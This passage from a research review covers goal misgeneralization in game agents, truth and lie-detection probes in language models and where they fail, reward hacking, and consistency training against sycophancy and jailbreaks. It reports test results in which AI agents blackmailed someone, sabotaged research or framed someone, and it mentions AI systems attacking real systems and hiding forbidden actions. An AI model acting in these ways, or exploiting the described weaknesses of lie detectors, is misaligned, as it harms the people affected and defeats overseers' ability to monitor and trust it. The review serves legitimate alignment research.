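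The highest possible score can rarely be calculated exactly, so a practical adversary has to use the best score the agent has achieved so far as an estimate. In keys and chests, this estimate was often too low because agents seldom do well by chance in mazes with few chests. The editing adversary therefore chose the wrong levels, and agents trained with it did worse than ordinarily trained ones.

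Unlike choosing environments by hand, this method doesn't require anyone to name the proxy goal. But it does require a game in which the cheese can move and a reward that is correct wherever the cheese is. An adversary that could choose only among the original CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right end, would find no regret in an agent that always runs right.

### Asking which goal was meant

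If developers can't train in distinguishing levels, or don't trust the reward there, they can look for other evidence about the intended goal. One approach is to keep several explanations of the training data and ask for help choosing between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this for classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, and illustrate it with cows on grass and camels on sand. They train a network with several output layers, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled training pictures, and training also pushes the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures from the new setting to be as close to statistically independent as possible. With the cows and camels, one head could learn the animal and another the background.

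Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer while using the same feature. Suppose half the new pictures show cows, and half of each kind of animal stand on grass. A head and its opposite would share one bit of information, since either answer reveals the other, while a head that detects the animal and one that detects the background would share none. After training, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. When the shortcut and the label matched perfectly in training, this method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two ways of retraining a network did with 128.

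Armstrong and colleagues took a similar approach to CoinRun with ACE, an algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. An agent trained on the original levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without reward. From the images, ACE produced two hypotheses about what earned reward, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one typical picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin, which provided one bit of information. The agent then trained briefly on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and maximized the average of the two hypotheses.

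| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.7% |

The agent with human help also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent left behind, which is better evidence of its goal than its score. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. Other researchers can't examine the algorithm in detail because it is proprietary. Both ACE and Lee and colleagues' method need unlabelled examples in which the two features don't coincide. Choosing among hypotheses takes a person much less work than building new environments, but the person can choose the right goal only if it is one of the hypotheses.

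Another option is for the agent to ask a supervisor what to do in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, using an agent trained on moved coins as the supervisor. The ordinary agent asked for help when it was unsure which move to make. This raised its reward, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that is confidently pursuing the wrong goal has little reason to be unsure when it sees the coin. The paper then tested having the agent ask when a program detected unusual images or unusual internal states. None of these methods clearly beat asking at random moments, because random requests bring some help before the agent passes the coin.

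Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the supervisor in the cheese maze. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the mouse for two thirds of the usual time, with the cheese in a region near the corner.
2. Show GPT-4 examples of the mouse's behaviour and ask how it might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse might be learning the cheese's location.
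3. Run the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, have GPT-4 compare pairs of its paths, and train a reward model to predict GPT-4's preferences.
4. Finish training in the original mazes, with the reward model supplying the reward.

The mouse did better in new mazes for seven of the ten region sizes. GPT-4 could supervise even though it was bad at solving mazes. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, but solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and those were all very short.

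There was no improvement when the region had size 1, which meant the cheese never moved during training. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute this to the fact that the goal could not be distinguished from its location. Even a perfect reward model would have given the same reward to a mouse that sought the cheese and one that sought the corner, because both follow the same path in those mazes. Information about the intended goal changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent also trains, or acts under guidance, in environments where the two goals require different actions.

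### Representing the goal and pursuing it

An agent that runs past the coin might not represent the coin internally, or it might represent the coin accurately and go elsewhere. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable agents does not determine the agent's goal. The remedy differs because an agent that already represents the coin needs only to use that representation, while one that doesn't has to learn it first.

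Trinh and colleagues found evidence that the CoinRun agent is of the first kind. They trained two helpers, directly on levels with moved coins, to decide when the agent should hand control to the supervisor. One helper received the game's images, and the other received only the agent's internal features from its second-to-last layer.

| What the helper saw | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
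|---|---|---|
| The game's images | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the images learned to ask when the coin appeared. The helper given the agent's features learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, because an earlier layer might still represent the coin, or the features might contain information about it that the second helper didn't learn to use. But it fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no difference to the critic.

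Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region in the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even if the path there was long. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on the context.

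Researchers found 128 grids of numbers, called channels, halfway through the network, and 11 of these marked the position of the cheese. To check that the agent used them, they replaced the 11 channels with copies from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could also steer the agent by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one channel, to a high value. The agent then often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the corner.

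So this agent had a working representation of the cheese but didn't always pursue it. Mini and colleagues also calculated how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese. Adding it a second time strengthened the signal about where the cheese was, but didn't make the agent more likely to seek it.

The difference between the two agents may come from their training. In the maze, the cheese moved around within its region, so keeping track of it led to reward sooner. In CoinRun, the coin was always beside the wall, so an agent gained nothing by noticing it. If this explanation is right, a little variation in training can be enough to teach an agent the right concept but not the right goal. Changing such an agent's goal might then take little data, much as retraining only the last layer was enough to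 correct the bird classifiers.

Working out what goal a network with millions of parameters has learned is laborious. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are decision trees, which choose each action through a series of readable yes-or-no tests. Its case study uses a small grid in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. A person can read the tree to check whether its tests refer to the goal's position or would send the agent to the corner wherever the goal was. This method is practical only where a small tree can play the game well.

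### Which goals agents learn

When several goals are consistent with training, something in the network or its history has to favour one of them. Brown and Young studied this in 2026 with agents that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

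Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' mouse had followed colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. Colour and shape predicted reward equally well throughout training in both studies, so requiring invariance could not have favoured either.

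Earlier goals also persisted. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. In a simplified version, each stage of training raises the values of the current goal's features equally until they add up to a fixed total. Suppose the total is 4 and all values start at zero:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
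| After further training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the second stage, red already supplies 2 of the 4 points, so the ring gains only 1. The agent values crosses more than rings, although the ring was its latest goal. Offered a black cross and a black ring, it would choose the cross about 2.7 times as often as the ring, because in the model the odds grow exponentially with the difference in value. Brown and Young saw both effects in their agents, which kept valuing features from the first stage and learned less about new features when the two goals shared one.

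In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, but it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm, and the preference for shape probably reflects that network's biases.

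## Evidence from language models and reward models

The maze agent had a representation of the cheese but did not always act on it. Researchers have similarly looked for an internal representation in language models of whether a statement is true. If a model has one, they could use it to catch outputs that contradict what the model has learned. Truth is also a good test of invariance because whether water boils at 100°C at sea level doesn't depend on who asks or how they phrase the question, although a model's answer might.

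### Do truth probes transfer?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations while leaving the language model unchanged. Most probes are linear and compute

score = θ·h + b

where h is the list of activations for a statement, and θ and b are fitted to statements that people have already labelled true or false. Geometrically, θ is a direction, and statements further along it get higher scores.

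In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of answers correctly on held-out TruthfulQA questions, but only 54% on average across eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on those other datasets, so the probe had mostly learned something specific to TruthfulQA.

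They then trained a single probe on more than 40 datasets combined. It reached about 70% on kinds of task absent from its training data. Adding datasets helped much more than adding examples, and ten examples from each dataset were enough for good results. This was ordinary training (ERM) on more varied data, without an invariance penalty.

Later studies mostly report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. Negation alone can bring the value close to 0. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts in a model's early layers reversed true and false for negated statements, while probes in the middle layers handled statements with and without negation. *Probing the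 Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, so some failures of older probes may come from the models rather than the method.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer between kinds of truth. They used statements that were true by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in ethics, where "true" meant that most people would approve of the behaviour described. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. The same probes nearly failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

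- In the first, a model answered a science question, then answered it again after a user claimed expertise and suggested an answer. The lies were cases in which the model switched to the user's answer.
- In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user had asked for.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the activations contain a direction that works across these datasets, although training on five kinds of truth did not find it. But the successful probe was trained on examples of both difficult kinds. Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new type of deception.

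To test whether the model uses these directions, they also shifted its activations along them and measured how strongly it favoured right answers over wrong ones. Most directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened this preference slightly, while the general direction weakened it slightly. The test used factual questions, which may have suited the specific directions. Still, the direction that was most stable across datasets did not help the model answer correctly, so a stable feature of the activations need not cause the model's behaviour.

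### What the probes track

Some researchers have tried to find truth without labels, using only the logical relations that truth must satisfy. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and trains a probe p to minimize

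[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes-or-no property of a question, some probe makes both terms of the contrast-consistent search loss zero. For example, a probe can track whether the question has an even number of letters. Write x⁺ for the question answered "yes" and x⁻ for the question answered "no". "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe assigns p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0. For a question with an odd number of letters, it assigns p(x⁺) = 0 and p(x⁻) = 1. Both terms are zero in each case, although the probe contains no information about cats.

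The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They gave a language model film reviews and randomly added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that don't use labels had previously recovered whether a review was positive. With the added words, their accuracy on that question fell to 50%, and they often detected which word was present instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the methods learned to predict her opinion. The model's activations still distinguished good reviews from bad ones, but less prominently. The consistency requirement ruled out so few features that the methods found the most prominent one.

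Labels determine which concept a probe learns only if no other concept fits them equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this problem for probes trained on contexts in which the model follows instructions. In those contexts the true answer is also the prescribed answer, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe learns, even though the activations contain enough information to recover the truth.

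Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how often this goes wrong. They had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant. They then tested eight existing probes. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could score well by recognizing the prompt. In a harder version, both the true and the false answer followed the character's prompt.

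Three further tests each set truth against one other cue. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made a false answer more probable than the true one. In the belief test, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief. In the compliance test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

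These are AUROC scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
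| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four probes treated obedient answers as true ones. The fourth was trained on almost 130,000 replies, by far the most of the eight existing probes, and did worst of these four on compliance.

The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. They trained it on the simple facts plus questions for which the prompt instructed the model to answer wrongly, and they labelled both possible answers by whether they were factually correct. This separated truth from obedience in part of the training data, much as moving the coin in a few levels separated it from the wall. The researchers acknowledge that the probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break those links.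 The probe's score on the characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters.

They expect that other misleading cues remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three single-cue tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than the tested cues must have caused this failure, and nobody has identified it.

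A successful probe of this kind also detects something narrower than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, and they kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly. If the assistant consistently gave a false answer, a probe that worked as intended would not flag it as a lie.

### Training models to ignore chosen cues

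Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses and learns from pairs in which a person preferred one response to the other. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses, the usual reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

People may prefer longer, more confident or more flattering responses, or these qualities may happen to accompany good ones. A reward model can learn to reward the qualities themselves, and a language model trained to maximize its score then learns to produce them.

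Causal reward modelling tries to stop this by requiring the score to stay the same when an irrelevant property changes. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues (2025) penalize a reward model if the distribution of its internal representations differs between, say, long and short responses. They applied the method to length, flattery, irrelevant concepts and demographic discrimination, a list they chose themselves.

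Such a penalty can remove too much. Suppose people want complete answers, and 80 of 100 complete answers are long, compared with 30 of 100 incomplete ones. A perfect reward model that gives 1 to complete answers and 0 to the rest will average 0.73 on long answers and 0.22 on short ones. Pushing these averages together would make the model worse. IRM makes the same mistake with the symptom at the two clinics. Wang and colleagues also tried comparing long and short responses separately within the preferred and rejected groups, which reduces the problem. Another test is to pad an answer with empty sentences and check that its score doesn't change, but somebody has to judge that the sentences are empty.

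One can list the qualities that should matter instead of listing misleading cues. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Pragya Srivastava and colleagues asked a language model to name the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy. They then generated pairs of answers that differed in one of these qualities, and pairs that differed only in other ways and should count as ties. The concept of a good answer comes from the language model, which learned it largely from human text.

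Consistency training applies a similar idea to the language model itself. In the version that *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) calls bias-augmented consistency training, researchers:

1. Choose a clean prompt, such as a factual question.
2. Record the model's own response y to it.
3. Write other versions of the prompt that add a cue, such as "I think the answer is Jupiter".
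4. Train the model to give the response y to those versions too, by minimizing −Σ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability of y given prompt x and the sum covers all the altered prompts.

A second version, activation consistency training, makes the model's internal activations on the altered prompts match those on the clean one.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two methods, matching responses and matching activations, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, and a jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the model complies. Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Matching responses gave a stronger defence against jailbreaks, while matching activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers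 had expected training on activations to work better than it did.

The researchers again choose the cue by deciding which versions of a prompt should get the same response. This is easy for a question about planets. But if a patient writes "I think I'm allergic to penicillin", the patient's opinion is evidence, and a model trained to ignore it would give dangerous advice.

A consistent model may also be consistently wrong. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which compares four such methods on five models, measures sycophancy as

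P(suggested answer | prompt with the suggestion) − P(suggested answer | clean prompt)

If a model gives the suggested answer 60% of the time with the suggestion and 10% without it, the measure is 50 percentage points. A model that gives the same wrong answer either way scores zero, the best result, so the paper also checks accuracy on a standard set of questions. Because the method copies the model's response to the clean prompt, it may also spread faults in that response to other prompts. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 result by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

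### Alignment training and new situations

Training against a list of cues helps only with cues that someone has thought of, but developers also want a model to behave well in situations that nobody listed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic approached this problem with its Claude models. Anthropic used three tests in which a model acting as an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

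To fix this, they first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it did not misbehave when given the opportunity. In a second version, the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the model's choice. In a third dataset, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
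| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions and reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of scenarios like the tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone with access to email. The difference between the two kinds of training was clearer in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never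 blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

One explanation is that in the first dataset, acting ethically always coincided with refusing a recognizable kind of trap, so a model could learn to refuse the trap and little else. Advice to users contains no such trap. But most of the gain came from the content of the responses rather than the change of situation. Claude drafted each response in the advice data and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

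Another experiment isolates the effect of breadth better. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which users made harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Performance on the three tests then improved slightly but significantly faster during reinforcement learning. The extra material was irrelevant to the right response, so varying it may have made the model less likely to treat good behaviour as belonging only in simple chats.

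What a model has learned earlier also affects how it generalizes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could generalize to different values, because the examples fit both sets of values and the documents determined which set the model learned. Earlier training partly determined what Brown and Young's maze agents learned, too. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model with little other alignment training. The documents and stories were not aimed at the tests.

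Training aimed at specific faults can also work beyond the settings it targeted. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents optimized for several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one.

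Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent cases in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His judgment is a broad one, so it is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues' specific experiments. Some training generalizes much better than other training, and developers can't yet reliably predict which training will generalize well.

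None of this work applied an invariance penalty. It is evidence that varied data and explained reasons help under ordinary training, but it doesn't show whether comparing the sources with a method like IRM would add anything. The human values came from a constitution that people at Anthropic wrote, not from what the sources had in common. The most effective data was text that Claude had revised to match that constitution.

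### Testing answers for invariance

In a 2021 talk, *Enhancing the robustness of massive language models via invariant risk minimization*, Robert West presented data showing that language models trained with IRM did better on new kinds of data than ordinarily trained ones. But Lopez-Paz gives two reasons why IRM has disappointed in general. A label such as "cow" supplies only a few bits of information, so many different rules fit the labels equally well. The exact objective is also too hard to optimize.

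Lopez-Paz thinks language models could avoid the first problem because they can write out their reasoning. A classifier outputs only the label "waterbird", whereas a language model might write that it doesn't recognize the bird but can see water behind it. Such text exposes a shortcut only if it describes how the model really reached its answer, which he notes is not guaranteed.

He therefore proposes looking for invariance when the model answers a question, not when it trains:

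1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
3. Give it all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
4. If they have nothing in common, have it decline to answer.
5. Optionally, train the model on the question and the invariant answer.

Lopez-Paz sketches a method, modelled on Nozick's account of objectivity, that prompts a language model from several perspectives. For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The method varies the prompt itself, whereas the common technique of majority voting samples many answers to one prompt. Lopez-Paz reports no experiments.

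Choosing perspectives is at least as hard here as choosing environments was for IRM. Lopez-Paz suggests personas as one kind of perspective, but von Klinski and colleagues' models denied well-known facts when they played a flat-earther or a conspiracy theorist. If the flat-earther is among the perspectives, the shape of the Earth is no longer invariant, and the model should not give an answer about it. Leaving the flat-earther out gives the right answer, but we leave it out because we already know the Earth is round. Lopez-Paz accepts that too many perspectives can leave an empty answer, and hopes the model can revise the list as it compares answers.

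He also concedes that the perspectives of one model are not independent sources. They can reveal that an answer depends on how the question is framed, but not that the whole training corpus is wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. If all five agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.1%. Now suppose that on 5% of questions all the sources have copied the same error, and that otherwise they err independently as before. If all five agree, the chance that they are wrong is now about 14%. With ten sources that all agree, it is about 33%. Unanimity is less reliable with ten sources because it is more likely that at least one errs independently and prevents agreement on the right answer, whereas sources that copied the same error still all agree.

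Lopez-Paz recommends detecting such errors by using other models, looking up documents, or doing experiments. But other models and documents may share the error. For about thirty years, biology textbooks agreed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, so comparing textbooks would not have revealed the mistake. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the number to 46 in 1956 by preparing cells better and counting again.
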